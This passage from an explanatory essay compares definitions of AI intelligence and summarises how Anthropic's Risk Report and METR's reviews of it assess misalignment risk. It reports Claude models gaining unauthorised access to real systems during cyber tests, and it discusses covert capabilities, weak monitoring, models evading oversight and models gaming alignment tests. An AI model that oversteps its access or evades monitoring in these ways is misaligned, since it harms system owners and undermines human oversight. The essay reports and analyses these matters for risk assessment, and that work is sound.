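| Speed of learning new skills | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations | It masters new software within minutes | It needs retraining for each new task | Harm from skills it already has |
| Survival and self-maintenance | Energy, repair and copying | Systems pay for and copy themselves | They can't run without people's help | Damage by systems that depend on people |
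| Keeping futures open | Resources and freedom of action | Agents gather access they don't need | Agents give up access when a task ends | Harm from one narrow task |
| Bits per joule | Energy and cost | Dangerous abilities become cheap | Each task stays expensive | Wasteful systems with rich owners |
| Cognitive work, Murfet's restatement | The combined effect of many systems | Institutions change faster than people can follow | People can still understand and reverse decisions | Which particular system to fix |

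An event that looks alarming under one definition of intelligence can look irrelevant under another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another company's set-up let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

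Someone who defines intelligence as success at reaching goals should find these incidents worrying, because the models kept working towards an assigned outcome by means nobody had authorised. Someone who looks for self-maintenance would see nothing new, since the models weren't trying to feed or copy themselves. A regulator who relied only on a compute threshold would also learn nothing from the incidents, because they didn't change the amount of training computation.

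### How evaluators judge risk in practice

Companies and outside evaluators mostly avoid the problem of definition by asking about capabilities, safeguards and alignment, which is the match between a model's goals and what its developers intend. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*). Anthropic's case that misalignment poses a low risk rests on eight claims, none of which is about how intelligent the models are. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and several concern whether safeguards would prevent harm if it were present.

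METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

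The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Of the steps in the argument without the word "intelligence", they put most weight on capability and control, and they had little confidence in the evidence about goals. That is a sensible way to judge present models, but it is less reassuring about future ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model still misread some subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting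 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

These are the capabilities most likely to be Chalmers's G. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

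Measuring goals is even harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the tests. If a future model could reliably evade monitoring, evaluators would lose their main reason for calling the risk low and would have to rely on this evidence about its goals.
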